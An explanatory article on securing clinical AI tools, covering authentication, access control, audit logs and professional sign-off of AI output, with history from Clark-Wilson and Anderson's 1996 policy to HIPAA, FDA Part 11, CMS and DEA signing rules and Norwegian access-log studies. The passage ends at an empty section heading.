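# Security of clinical AI systems: authentication, access control and expert sign-off

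## What has to be protected in a clinical AI tool

Clinical AI tools read patient data and produce output for health professionals, such as a warning, a measurement, a draft note or an answer to a question. In most designs, a professional has to check that output before it affects anyone's care. Securing such a tool means keeping outsiders away from the patient data, as with any medical software, and also controlling who can alter or approve the model's output.

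Doctors already use these tools widely. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, which surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026, over 80% used AI professionally, double the share in 2023. In November, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported on another survey, in which many physicians used AI to review medical literature and make clinical decisions.

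### The kinds of tool

Image analysis software looks for findings in scans. One type is triage software, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines as software that prioritises time-sensitive images for prespecified clinical users without providing any other information about the images. Risk alerts warn staff about a patient, for instance when two prescribed drugs interact or vital signs suggest the patient will soon deteriorate. Older alerts apply fixed rules, while many newer ones use machine learning.

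Ambient scribes record a consultation and draft a clinical note. The note summarises the consultation rather than transcribing it verbatim, according to guidance from the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care quoted in the eye-care magazine mivision. Other tools draft replies to patients' messages for a clinician to edit and send. Question-answering tools summarise research or guidelines for clinicians; nearly 40% of the physicians in the AMA survey used AI for this, 26 percentage points more than in 2024. The newest tools, AI agents, choose and carry out actions such as querying a record.

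Clinical AI tools need access to very different information. A triage program needs one scan, while a scribe picks up everything said in the room, including what the patient says about other people. A question-answering tool may need no patient data, but a doctor can still paste some in. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025) warns that software updates can widen what a tool does without the clinician being notified. A scribe that starts adding recommended tests to its summaries, for example, becomes a medical device under Australian law. Permissions set before an update may therefore not suit the tool afterwards.

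### One flagged bleed, from scanner to signed record

In a hypothetical case, a woman comes to an emergency department after a fall, and a doctor orders a CT scan of her head. The scanner sends the images to the hospital's picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which stores and serves medical images. The images are sent in DICOM, the standard format and network protocol for medical images, and the files include her name and date of birth. That makes them protected health information (PHI), the term in US law for health information that identifies a person or could do so.

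The hospital's worklist program, which holds the queue of scans awaiting a reader, then passes a copy of the scan to the AI software. One real product of this type is Scaida BrainCT-ICH, which the FDA (2025) cleared to flag suspected bleeding inside the skull. It receives the images and returns a finding of suspected bleed or no suspected bleed, which the worklist displays because the software has no screen of its own. It does not alter the images or remove any case from the queue, and the radiologist who gets the notification remains responsible for viewing the full scan.

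In the invented hospital, the flag moves the woman's scan to the top of the list. Dr Rao, the radiologist on call, logs in with a password and a token. This is authentication, the check that a person or program is who or what it claims to be. The AI software must also authenticate, with its own credential, before the PACS accepts anything from it. The system then checks whether Dr Rao may open the scan, reject the flag or sign a report. This is authorisation, which determines what an authenticated person or program may see or do. A hospital porter with a valid login would not be allowed to do any of these things.

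Dr Rao reads the images, finds a thin layer of blood over the left side of the brain, accepts the flag, dictates a report and signs it at 02:41. Sign-off means that a named professional approves an output or entry and takes responsibility for it. The report then enters the electronic health record (EHR), the software in which the hospital keeps and signs patient records, and the emergency doctor acts on it. Throughout, the systems record who opened, changed or signed what, and when, in a chronological audit log. The hospital has set its permissions as follows, though another might set them differently.

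| Stage | Who can see it | Who can change it | What goes into the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan in the PACS | Radiology staff and the team treating the woman | Senior radiographers can correct her details; nobody edits the images | Who stored the scan, who opened it, when |
| Copy sent to the AI software | The software, and the vendor's engineers if the hospital admits them | Nobody | Sending and receiving system, time, any access by an engineer |
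| Flag on the worklist | Radiologists, and anyone on the notification list | The software sets it; a radiologist can reject it | Result, software version, people notified |
| Draft report on Dr Rao's screen | Dr Rao and the trainee on duty | Both, until signature | Each saved version, the verdict on the flag |
| Signed report in the EHR | The treating team and the patient | Nobody overwrites it; Dr Rao can add a dated correction | Signer, time, every later opening and correction |

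Dr Rao's verdict on the flag is the least familiar item here, since older radiology systems had no machine finding to judge. IHE (Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise), which writes specifications for connecting medical software, has published one for recording such verdicts, *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025), for trial use. Under AIRA, a reviewer can mark each AI result as accepted, rejected or modified, add a finding that the AI missed, or record that the result was impossible to judge. The software stores these verdicts in a separate object under the name of a "verifying observer". If the reviewer corrects something, a new result replaces the old one. The archive hides the rejected version from ordinary searches so that surgeons don't come across it, but quality staff with special access can still retrieve it.

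IHE lists the events that each system must be able to log, including queries, the opening of a study and the rejection of a result. However, its specification only "strongly recommends" pairing these systems with IHE's standard for audit trails and secure connections. A product could therefore follow the rules for recording verdicts and still keep a poor log of who looked at them.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

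The US security rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires hospitals and other "covered entities" to ensure the confidentiality, integrity and availability of all the electronic protected health information (PHI) they hold or send. The same duty applies to their "business associates", the outside companies that handle PHI for them, which usually include the vendor of a cloud-based AI tool.

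Confidentiality means that information reaches only the people and programs with a right to it. Suppose the notification about the woman's scan also goes to the phone of a doctor who left the hospital last month, because nobody took him off the list. The scan and report are correct and she gets the right treatment, but a person with no part in her care has her name and a picture of her brain. Rapid NCCT Stroke, for example, notifies users through the PACS, by email or on a mobile device and attaches compressed preview images, according to a comparison the FDA (2026) published in clearing a newer product, the stroke triage tool Annalise Enterprise. Each of those channels needs its own list of recipients, which somebody has to keep current.

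Integrity means that nobody and nothing has improperly altered or destroyed the data. A software fault might attach the woman's flag to the next patient in the queue, even if no outsider has seen any data and every login was genuine. Dr Rao would then open a normal scan first, probably see that it was normal, and reject the flag as a false alarm. The woman would be harmed because her scan would drop back to its ordinary place in the queue.

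The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines availability as data being "accessible and useable upon demand by an authorized person". If the AI server goes down at midnight, the woman's scan waits in the usual queue, as it would have before the hospital bought the tool. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (2026), a review, cites one deployment in which AI cut the median time to detection of a bleed from 512 minutes to 19. A department that has reorganised its night work around such a tool loses more in an outage than the tool's status as an aid suggests. A scan the software never processed may also look identical on the worklist to one it found clear, because neither has a flag. The FDA documents for Annalise Enterprise caution users not to treat the absence of a notification as ruling out a stroke, and the possibility of an outage is a second reason for that caution.

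Measures that protect one security property can weaken another. For example, a session that locks after two minutes of inactivity keeps passers-by from seeing the record, but it also locks Dr Rao out when her hands are full.

### What a signature claims

The finished report carries Dr Rao's name and the time, 02:41. Readers will usually assume that she signed it, was qualified and permitted to do so, and examined what she was signing. The evidence for these claims comes from different sources, and a system can have strong evidence for one and none for another.

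Authentication supports the claim that Dr Rao's signature is hers, but doesn't prove it. The Code of Federal Regulations defines authentication as "the corroboration that a person is the one claimed". If Dr Rao walked away from an unlocked workstation and a colleague finished the report there, the record would show an accurate time but falsely name her as the person who finished it.

A clinician is entitled to sign only if she is qualified and has permission. Her qualification rests on a medical licence and specialist training, which people check outside the software. Her permission depends on the settings an administrator gave her account. A trainee's account may allow final signatures by mistake, and a qualified visiting specialist may be unable to sign because nobody has set up her account yet. The software enforces the settings but cannot tell on its own whether they are right.

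The claim that she examined the output is the hardest to support. The audit log may show that she opened the scan at 02:33 and signed eight minutes later. That rules out her having signed without opening the images, but it does not show that she looked at the slices with the blood on them, or that she formed her own view before she saw the flag.

Teaching hospitals faced a version of this problem long before AI, because senior doctors there sign readings that trainees have drafted. UTHealth Houston's *Teaching Physician Attestations* explains that Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme, pays for the interpretation of a scan if a teaching physician performs it or reviews it with the trainee. A signature alone is not always enough. Under the federal rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Teaching setting requirements for the interpretation of diagnostic radiology*, the medical record must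 document the extent of the teaching physician's participation. When Medicare's administrators introduced the policy, they assumed that a teaching physician who was the only one to sign had done the reading personally. If a trainee had prepared and signed the interpretation, they wanted a statement that the senior doctor had personally reviewed both the image and the trainee's reading, and had agreed with the reading or revised it.

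That assumption about the lone signature fits AI badly, because a model does not sign its drafts as a trainee does. A report that Dr Rao wrote from scratch can look the same as an AI draft she approved without reading. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care asks clinicians to label records that AI helped to create, so readers at least know there was a draft to check. It also holds clinicians accountable for every AI output that informs a decision or a record, and warns them of automation bias, the tendency to trust a tool's output over one's own judgement. Dr Rao might, for example, report a harmless calcium deposit as blood because the software flagged it, or miss real blood because the software didn't flag it.

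Even when an AI result is explicitly marked "accepted", this may mean only that nobody objected to it. When a hospital assesses results to monitor a tool's performance, IHE has the reviewer document the incorrect findings and treats all others as accepted automatically. The specification does provide a code for the basis of each assessment, which distinguishes a human review from an automated comparison between the AI result and a radiologist's report. *AI Result Approval for Imaging (AIRAI)* (Kämmerer, Schroeder and colleagues, 2024), the proposal that led to the specification, raises the question of whether a report that does not mention a collapsed lung is enough to validate an AI result that found none, given that the radiologist might also have missed the collapse.

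### Two meanings of "expert validation"

Kämmerer and colleagues used "validation" for a radiologist's check of an individual result, a hospital's acceptance test of a model, and later monitoring of the model's performance. Vendors and researchers use the word just as loosely. A claim that experts validated a tool may mean only that specialists measured its accuracy on old scans, or only that a specialist approves each result before anyone acts on it.

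The testing of Scaida BrainCT-ICH is an example of expert review in a study. According to the FDA summary, the company collected 294 past scans from three US institutions, and three certified neuroradiologists labelled each one as showing a bleed or not. The software's results were then compared with these labels. The software caught 86.7% of the bleeds (sensitivity), missing about 25 of 188, and correctly identified 88.7% of the scans without one (specificity), with about 12 false alarms out of 106. The neuroradiologists' labels were used to measure the software's accuracy, not to approve anything for a patient's care.

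Such figures describe a model's average behaviour and are a fairly weak guide to whether the flag in front of Dr Rao is correct. Nearly two thirds of the test scans showed a bleed, far more than an emergency department would normally see. If 100 of every 1,000 scans in her hospital showed one, the same error rates would produce about 87 correct flags and 102 false ones, and miss 13 bleeds. More than half the flags would be wrong, even though the tool had passed its validation. Performance can also vary with local conditions. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (2026), a study in an emergency department, found high accuracy overall but a relative decline during night shifts, which is when Dr Rao is working.

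Sign-offs cannot replace validation, because the rate at which radiologists accept an AI tool's flags does not measure its accuracy. IHE explains that during reporting, a radiologist marks the findings that belong in the report and may leave others without a verdict, including correct ones. For performance statistics, somebody has to document every wrong or missed finding and account for all the rest, a separate job that a radiologist on call does not have time to do.

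Moscow's health system separates the diagnosis of individual patients from the evaluation of its AI services. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (2025) describes how the AI services process a head CT within six minutes, after which a radiologist who can see the AI result forms a conclusion about the patient. The AI result and the radiologist's conclusion both go into a database. Each month, experts evaluate a random sample of 80 studies for each active AI service.

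## 1987–2010: rules for opening and signing a record

The permissions on the woman's scan control who may open the record and how people may change it. In 1987, two Americans set out how to control changes to business data, and in 1996 a British policy applied access controls to medical records. US regulators then wrote rules on access and signatures that still govern the systems to which hospitals now add AI tools.

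### Clark and Wilson: controlled changes

In April 1987 David Clark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Wilson of the accountants Ernst & Whinney presented a paper on what businesses need from computer security. They argued that researchers had served the military's interest in secrecy and neglected integrity. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, from a meeting that October, lists the three parts of their alternative: well-formed transactions, separation of duties and an audit trail. (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.)

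In a well-formed transaction, a user changes data only through an approved program that keeps the data consistent. For example, a bookkeeper enters a payment, and the program moves the sum from one account to another. She cannot type a new balance into the ledger herself. The system stores each permission as a combination of a user, a program that the user may run, and the data that the program may access. One of Dr Rao's permissions might combine her account, the "add correction" function and the reports she has signed. None of her permissions includes a function that overwrites those reports.

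A well-formed transaction can still be false, because the program cannot check whether the goods on an invoice arrived. Clark and Wilson therefore required three different people to authorise the order, record the delivery and approve the payment, so that a thief would need an accomplice. They applied the same principle to the people who run the system by barring anyone who certifies a program from using it.

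In their model, an approved program must either turn data from outside, such as anything a user types, into a valid entry or reject it. An AI draft is outside data, and the signing function is the program that admits it to the record. That function can check that the patient number exists and that no field is empty, but a person still has to check that the blood is on the left side of the brain.

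### Anderson: a list of readers for each record

In the mid-1990s Britain's National Health Service planned a nationwide computer network, and doctors feared for their patients' privacy. The British Medical Association asked the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson for a security policy. In *Security in Clinical Information Systems*, Anderson (1996) argued that the main threat came from insiders, and that it grew as more people gained access to larger collections of records. He was hardly worried that a receptionist could open the records of 2,000 patients, but very worried that 32,000 receptionists might each be able to open the records of 56 million.

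The first of Anderson's nine principles requires every identifiable record to have an access control list naming the people or groups who may read it and add to it. The system blocks everyone else. One clinician on the list is responsible for the record, and only she may change the list. She must tell the patient who is on it and get consent to add anyone, except in an emergency or where the law provides otherwise. Anderson rejected the usual "need to know" test for professionals because he thought it let administrators gradually weaken a right that belonged to the patient.

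Notifying patients is also a security measure. Someone might bribe a hospital employee to request a record from a family doctor by claiming that the patient has arrived unconscious. When the doctor's practice calls the hospital back, it reaches a genuine employee, so the call does not expose the fraud. But the patient later gets a notice about an emergency that never happened, which can reveal it.

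Other principles forbid anyone to delete clinical information before its retention period ends, so clinicians correct mistakes by adding to the record. The system must also log the name, date and time for every access, even if the person only reads the record. If a whole ward shared a password, the log would not show who had opened the record. Anderson knew of a case in which a psychiatric patient used a ward terminal to alter prescription data "with murderous intent".

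The seventh principle covers copying between records, and it matters for any program that writes summaries. If L(A) is the list of people who may open record A, then information from A may go into record B only if

L(B) ⊆ L(A),

that is, only if everyone who can open B can already open A. Take a patient whose general record is open to his doctor, her partner and a nurse, while his record of treatment for depression is open to his doctor alone. She may copy from the general record into the restricted one, but not the other way. A program that has read both may write only where every reader is on both lists, which leaves the doctor and the patient.

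Under this principle, only people with access to every part of a chart could open an AI summary of the whole chart. A summary for the emergency team would have to omit the restricted record, so the team might miss something important. Anderson did not claim to have solved this problem. He expected clinicians to favour a discreet flag showing only that hidden information existed, but he knew that missing information can also reveal what was hidden. Dutch doctors had removed patients' records from their computers after a cancer diagnosis, and insurers learned to treat a blank record as a probable sign of cancer.

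### Roles instead of lists

Under role-based access control, a hospital grants permissions to job roles such as nurse or radiologist, and each user gets the permissions of their role. Software had used improvised versions of this since the 1970s, and David Ferraiolo and Richard Kuhn published a general model in 1992. NIST's *Role Based Access Control* gives the model's three rules. A user must have an active role to do anything beyond logging in, must be authorised to hold that role, and can carry out only the actions that the role permits.

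Roles differ from the groups in Anderson's lists because users get permissions only through roles. In an ordinary group system, an administrator can also give permissions directly to one person, and after some years nobody can easily tell who can do what. In the role-based model, when a nurse moves to another department, the administrator changes her role, which removes her old permissions.

Anderson described hospitals with 2,000 staff and a million patient records. Using roles, such a hospital needs about 2,000 assignments and a table of what each role may do, instead of a million lists. Software could fill in most of those lists from ward rosters, however, and Anderson allowed for this with groups such as "any clinical staff on duty in the same ward as the patient", provided that the log still named the individual.

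Roles have a weakness because they describe a person's work but not which patients that person is caring for. Dr Rao's role lets her open head scans, and on that basis alone she could open her neighbour's. In 2008 a blogger objected that a doctor should need to be the particular patient's attending doctor. NIST answers that the 1992 model grants access "only if" the role fits, not "if" it fits. A designer can therefore add a second condition at the moment of access.

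That is a fair reading of the model, but the hospital still has the hard task of supplying reliable, current data on who is treating whom. Anderson's policy focuses on that relationship and gives much less detail on what each reader may do, since it assumes that any clinician who can read a record can also add to it. A clinical AI tool needs both the role, which determines whether a user may sign CT reports at all, and the access list, which determines for which patients.

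Roles also work well for enforcing Clark and Wilson's separation of duties. The US national standard for role-based access control, adopted in 2004, describes two ways to separate conflicting roles. A hospital can prohibit anyone from holding both the role that grants signing rights and the role that signs. Or it can let a person hold both but use only one per session, which is more practical in a small clinic but gives weaker protection.

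### The HIPAA Security Rule

US regulators chose neither model. Their draft security rule for electronic PHI under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) called for access based on role, user or context. The technical section of the final rule, issued in 2003, instead requires unique user identification and a procedure for emergencies, according to the regulators' commentary, which a law firm reproduces in Bricker's *HIPAA Security Regulations*. Regulators put decisions about who should have access in a separate administrative standard.

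The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical safeguards* contains five standards, some of them with more detailed "implementation specifications".

| Standard | What the organisation must do | Detailed specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Admit only people and programs that have access rights | Unique user identification (required); emergency access procedure (required); automatic logoff (addressable); encryption (addressable) |
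| Audit controls | Record and examine activity in systems that hold PHI | None |
| Integrity | Protect PHI from improper alteration or destruction | A mechanism to confirm that nobody has altered the data without authority (addressable) |
| Person or entity authentication | Verify that whoever seeks access is who they claim to be | None |
| Transmission security | Guard PHI as it crosses a network | Integrity controls (addressable); encryption (addressable) |

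Unique identification makes the other requirements useful, because a log entry for a shared account such as "Ward 4" does not identify a person. The access standard covers "software programs" as well as people, so an AI tool that reads the PACS needs its own access rights. The audit standard requires the organisation to record and examine activity but sets no timetable, so a hospital that checks its logs once a year could argue that it complies. The authentication standard is equally unspecific and does not mention passwords, tokens or how many kinds of proof a login needs.

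The five standards and the specifications marked "required" bind everyone. Addressable specifications also carry obligations, though the word is easily misread as "optional". For each one, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Security standards* requires the organisation to assess whether the measure is reasonable and appropriate in its own setting. If it is, the organisation must adopt it. If not, the organisation must document why and use an equivalent alternative where a reasonable one exists. The Department of Health and Human Services' *What is the difference between addressable and required implementation specifications* confirms that an organisation may adopt neither the measure nor an alternative, as long as it documents the decision and the risk assessment behind it.

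The two-minute logoff can lock Dr Rao out in the middle of her work. The hospital might instead lock the reading-room door and have workstations lock when a user removes her badge, a choice it can defend in writing. A hospital that had simply never switched on the logoff could not defend that in writing, even if its workstations behaved the same way.

The federal rule requires two of the seven specifications in the table and leaves the other five open. The US military health system chose differently. Health.mil's *Info Paper Specifications Standards and Implementation* (2015) states that the Defense Department's own regulation required all but three. For civilian hospitals, the distinction between required and open specifications was still in force in August 2026, although regulators have proposed removing most of it.

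### What makes an electronic signature valid

The HIPAA safeguards govern who may enter a system but don't cover signing. The FDA had addressed signatures earlier, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), usually called Part 11. It applies to records that FDA regulations require, such as a drug company's manufacturing and trial records. Dr Rao's everyday reports fall outside it, but it defines a signature more fully than the rules that cover her.

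Part 11 requires a signature to have at least two components, such as an identification code and a password, unless it uses biometrics. A person who signs several records in one unbroken session must give all the components for the first record and at least one that only she can use for each of the rest. After a break, she must give them all again. The organisation must verify her identity before assigning her a signature, and must never reassign that signature to anyone else. It must also apply separation of duties, so that misuse by another person would require at least two people to cooperate.

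A signature can require two components, an identification code and a password, without requiring two factors. If the code is printed on a badge or easy to guess from a name, anyone who learns the password can sign.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Signature manifestations* requires a signed record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and what the signature means, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. Any human-readable copy must show the same information. The distinction between these meanings is useful for AI drafts, because "authorship" would be misleading on a report that a model wrote and Dr Rao corrected, while "review" would describe what she was supposed to do. But if the software has one button that adds "reviewed and approved" to everything, a reader learns nothing about the particular report from those words.

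Finally, the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) requires each signature to be linked to its record, so that nobody can cut it out or copy it and use it by ordinary means to falsify another record. Part 11 does not prescribe a technique. One good method is a digital signature, in which software computes a short code from the exact contents of the record and seals it with a secret key. If someone later changes "left" to "right", the code no longer matches. This protects the record from undetected changes after signing, but it does not catch errors that were already in the draft.

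### Why nobody may sign text they cannot see

The main US rule for hospital records is in the conditions that hospitals must meet to treat Medicare patients. Every entry must be legible, complete, dated and timed, and the person responsible for providing or evaluating the service must have "authenticated" it. Here the word has an older meaning, sign-off rather than login.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, issued *Revised Appendix A, "Interpretive Guidelines for Hospitals"* (2009) to tell its inspectors how to apply the rule. A hospital must have a way to establish who wrote each entry. It must also require each author to take a specific action to verify that the entry is theirs, or their responsibility, and that it is accurate. Authors may not give their signature stamps or codes to anyone else. If records are electronic, the hospital must show how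 it prevents changes after sign-off.

In the same guidance, CMS rejects two shortcuts that would save doctors from returning to the record to sign a dictated note after a typist types it up some hours later. A hospital cannot count the note as signed at dictation, because a practitioner cannot authenticate an entry that nobody has transcribed yet or that the system cannot display. It also cannot treat the note as signed because the doctor did not object within a set period, such as a few days.

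A doctor who signs a dictated record without reading it can't meet her duty to verify its accuracy, because the typist might have heard "no bleed" as "new bleed". For the same reason, CMS wants the signature to have its own date and time. A heart tracing may show when the machine made it, but not when a doctor looked at it.

CMS has looser rules for text that somebody else wrote in advance. A doctor who uses a preprinted set of orders signs the last page, which states the number of pages, and initials any changes, but need not initial every ticked box. With an electronic set, one signature on the final order is enough. CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Hospital Conditions of Participation* (2006) revised the requirements for signing verbal orders, the spoken instructions that a nurse writes down. Under the rule as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), either the practitioner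 who gave the order or another practitioner responsible for the patient's care may sign it.

Dictation is the closest precedent for AI drafts, since in both cases a doctor signs sentences she did not write down. But a typist tries to reproduce the doctor's words, whereas an ambient scribe summarises the conversation and can add something nobody said. Checking the draft from memory is then less reliable, because the doctor has no sentence of her own to compare it with.

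The 2009 CMS guidance bars doctors from signing notes they cannot view. This rule is also easier to satisfy with AI than with a typist, because the draft is ready within seconds and the doctor can view it before she signs. If she signs without reading it, she breaches her duty to verify it, but nothing in the record shows that she didn't read it. More recent laws on human review of AI output are meant to address that case.

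### Signing for controlled drugs

The strictest of these signing rules cover drugs that people misuse or sell, such as opioids. The Drug Enforcement Administration's *Electronic Prescriptions for Controlled Substances* (2010) set the terms on which doctors could prescribe them electronically. The resulting requirements, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Electronic Prescriptions* (2010), cover every step from proving the doctor's identity to checking afterwards what somebody signed in her name. Suppose Dr Lind has just joined the emergency department in Dr Rao's hospital and wants to prescribe oxycodone for a man with a broken wrist.

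A hospital doctor starts with identity proofing. The hospital's credentialing office compares her with her government photo ID and checks that her state licence is in good standing. It also checks that she is registered with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) or may prescribe under the hospital's registration. A separate office or an outside company then issues her credential. A doctor in private practice goes to an approved credential provider, which must issue the credential through two channels, such as email and telephone, so that someone who has broken into the doctor's email does not receive all of it.

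Dr Lind's credential proves who she is but does not yet let her sign. Two people must approve the list of doctors with signing rights, and the list then goes to a separate part of the hospital, where one person enters the permission and another activates it. Involving at least four people makes it harder for a dishonest administrator to create a false prescriber. A small practice needs only two, provided that the one who activates the permission is a registered prescriber and uses two-factor authentication. If Dr Lind loses her token or leaves the hospital, the hospital must end her signing permission on the day it finds out.

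The regulation lets a doctor's "agent", such as an assistant, enter the prescription data, including the drug, dose and directions, but only the doctor may sign. The doctor may not lend her token or share her password. Dr Lind is responsible if she approves a wrong quantity that her assistant entered. She would have the same duty to review the data if an AI program had entered it.

Before a prescriber signs, the software must show her the patient's name, the drug, its strength and form, the quantity, the directions, any refills, and her own details. She then marks the prescription as ready, and must review and mark it again if anyone changes those details. While the information is still on the screen, the software displays a statement that completing the next step means "you are legally signing the prescription(s)". It then asks for two of three kinds of proof: something she knows, such as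 a password; something she has, such as a token separate from the computer; or a biometric, such as a fingerprint. A fingerprint reader must not wrongly accept more than one stranger in a thousand.

Completing that check signs the record, so a colleague who finds the signer's workstation unlocked cannot sign as her without her token or finger. Anderson had warned in 1996 that a signature may have no legal force if a system can execute it in the signer's absence, and this design nearly rules out such signatures.

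The DEA rule also limits signing in bulk. Dr Lind can sign several prescriptions with one two-factor check only if they are all for the same patient and she has marked each one as ready with its details on display, so she cannot sign a whole day's queue at once. She could still mark them all without reading them. The DEA rule is still stricter than the hospital rule, because it requires the software to show the details on screen at the moment of signing, while CMS requires only that an entry can be viewed.

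Once Dr Lind has signed, the software adds a digital signature to the prescription, and any later change to the required information cancels the prescription. The software must analyse its audit trail every day for events such as attempted break-ins or changes to signing permissions. If the staff who manage those permissions judge that an event could have compromised prescription records, they have one business day to report it to the DEA and the software company. Each month, Dr Lind receives a log of every controlled drug prescribed in her name. If it contains a prescription she did not sign, she too has one business day to report it.

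## 2006–2022: access controls and audit logs in hospitals

Both HIPAA and Anderson's policy provide for access in an emergency, when a doctor treating an unconscious stranger cannot wait for an administrator to add her to the access list. Record systems usually have an emergency override, often called break-the-glass, that opens a normally closed record and logs the reason. Norwegian researchers found that most use of such overrides was unrelated to emergencies.

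### When the exception becomes routine

Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, analysed access logs from a hospital record system that relied heavily on exceptions to its role-based permissions. Staff used the exceptions routinely in many parts of the hospital. Searching the log for misuse was not feasible because it was so large and most of the reasons staff gave were chosen from a menu or explained nothing.

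*Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a Norwegian master's thesis on access control, reports figures from Røstad's later doctoral work. In one month, staff at eight hospitals in central Norway used a general exception 54,096 times, in 17% of all record openings, and the true emergency override 67 times. The general exception is for access that is lawful and ordinary from the user's point of view but that the permission rules did not allow, such as when a patient's diagnosis changes and another department takes over. Staff used it about 800 times for every emergency override, so the main fault lay in the everyday permissions.

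DIPS, then Norway's largest supplier of hospital record systems, calls the two functions green-light and blue-light access. For green-light access the user picks a listed reason, such as an enquiry from the patient, teaching or research. For blue-light access the user has to type a reason and then sees nearly all of the patient's medical data. Picking from a list easily becomes a reflex. According to Hystad, a project at Rikshospitalet in Oslo found that a third of the heaviest users of the general exception did not deliberately choose the reason they gave. Of 17 frequent users interviewed for the project, about half called the function irritating and the rest said they had got used to it.

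Designers have tried to make the emergency function harder to abuse. Some systems make users re-enter their password, close the record after a set time, or require a new override for each part of the record. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes that software infer the kind of emergency and release only the records with relevant labels. For the woman who fell, the software might release records of her allergies and blood thinners but not her psychiatric notes. If she had taken an overdose before she fell, the doctor would need those psychiatric notes most.

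Norway also tried to fix everyday permissions by tying access to particular patients. The national standard for health records called for "decision-based access", in which a decision about a patient's care gives whoever has to carry it out access to the record. In the standard's example, a surgeon decides that a patient should come back a year after his operation and registers the decision. A year later, a different doctor who has never met the patient opens the record by selecting that follow-up, and the system records the purpose. In DIPS, a ward admission, a planned appointment or a place on the operating list has the same effect without an extra click.

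*Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a Norwegian thesis, simulated role-based and decision-based access. It concluded that a large hospital using roles could not audit all its exceptions, that auditing even a few per cent of them would be a very large job, and that decision-based access would probably help. Sørlandet Hospital introduced the decision-based model in 2012, but could not fit the software to the work of all its users, and staff complained that the exceptions were cumbersome. The hospital then gave them wider access than it had planned.

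After inspecting the hospital trust in Bergen with the Norwegian Data Protection Authority, the Board of Health Supervision reported in 2008 that hospitals gave staff wide access so that they would not have to deal with exceptions, and set no date for that access to end after the patient left. It also thought that staff who snooped were unlikely to be caught. Between 2005 and 2009, the Data Protection Authority found faults in access control at every hospital trust it inspected.

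### Too loose and too tight at once

Staff surveys, which Hystad also collects, suggest that these permissions both allowed unjustified access and blocked access that staff needed. In a 2008 survey of 395 Norwegian doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers, 17.6% admitted that they had read a patient's record at least once out of curiosity or for another reason they did not consider justified. In the same survey, 26.5% said that a lack of access had prevented them from doing part of their job.

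In a 2011 survey of 264 staff at Oslo University Hospital, 13.6% admitted reading confidential information without a professional reason, and 51.9% agreed at least partly that they could open the records of patients they had no responsibility for. These are admissions of misconduct, so the true shares may well be higher. In a Swedish interview study, 40 of 41 people at a university hospital said colleagues had looked at records improperly. This is a poor measure of how many people did so, because all 40 may have been referring to the same colleague.

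In both Norwegian surveys, some respondents said they had not read information they should have read, because the log would show that they had opened it. The share was 5.1% in the 2008 survey and 14.7% in the Oslo survey, where the question was worded differently. Fear of the log presumably also prevents some snooping, but these figures indicate that it leaves some patients with clinicians who are not properly informed.

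### One row of an audit log

The law requires hospitals to keep the log that worries these clinicians, a long table with one row for each action. *Measuring Collaboration Through Concurrent Electronic Health Record Usage* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) includes rows from the log of an American neonatal intensive care unit, with codes in place of names. This is one of them:

| Field | Entry | How it can mislead |
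|---|---|---|
| Worker | A | A colleague may have been using A's account |
| Patient | 1 | A may have clicked on the wrong name |
| Action | "Chart review medications tab selected" | Opening a tab does not prove that anybody read it |
| Time | 4/5/2020 2:22:23 | A may have walked away a second later |

Many systems log additional fields. Under its current procedure, Sørlandet Hospital records the employee's role, position and department (Hovind, 2025, *Loggføring av aktivitet og kontroll av logger*). For systematic checks, the hospital adds the employee's job history and the patient's history of stays, so that an investigator can see whether a nurse was working on the patient's ward at the time. If the request came from another organisation, the log also has to identify that organisation.

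Everything else depends on the worker field in the audit log, and password sharing makes that field unreliable. *Information Security Behavior in Health Information Systems*, a review, lists password sharing and badly assigned permissions among the human threats that earlier studies had identified. If a nurse borrows a doctor's login, an investigator may question the doctor about records the nurse opened, and software that learns each user's habits will mix the nurse's with the doctor's.

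Staff are tempted to borrow logins when logging in is slow. In another Norwegian study that Hystad cites, 37% of 206 hospital staff said they postponed work because of access controls, and 25% said they had not looked at a patient's record before giving care. The study did not establish why, but staff said that logging in took too long.

The time field is weaker evidence than its precision suggests. Huilgol, Adler‐Milstein and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care*, point out that a log overstates the time spent on a record when a doctor leaves it open while seeing a patient, and can understate it when she has several windows open. Dr Rao's recorded eight minutes with the scan could include a phone call. Tewfik, Minzter and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia*, add that vendors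 store different amounts of detail and that studies have found varying degrees of inaccuracy in the logs. Courts still use them, for example to establish whether a clinician saw an important note immediately or hours later.

Dr Rao's work on a single head scan leaves log entries in the PACS, the worklist and the EHR, and these are hard to combine if each system uses its own format. IHE's audit trail profile addresses this with a common specification. According to *eHealth Cloud Security Challenges* (Al-Issa, Ottom and Tamrawi, 2019), a log that follows the profile holds enough information to show which patients' records a given user opened, which users opened a given patient's record, and which login attempts failed. The log can therefore show that Dr Rao opened the scan, but investigators have to look elsewhere to find out whether she had a good reason.

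### Three ways to search for snooping

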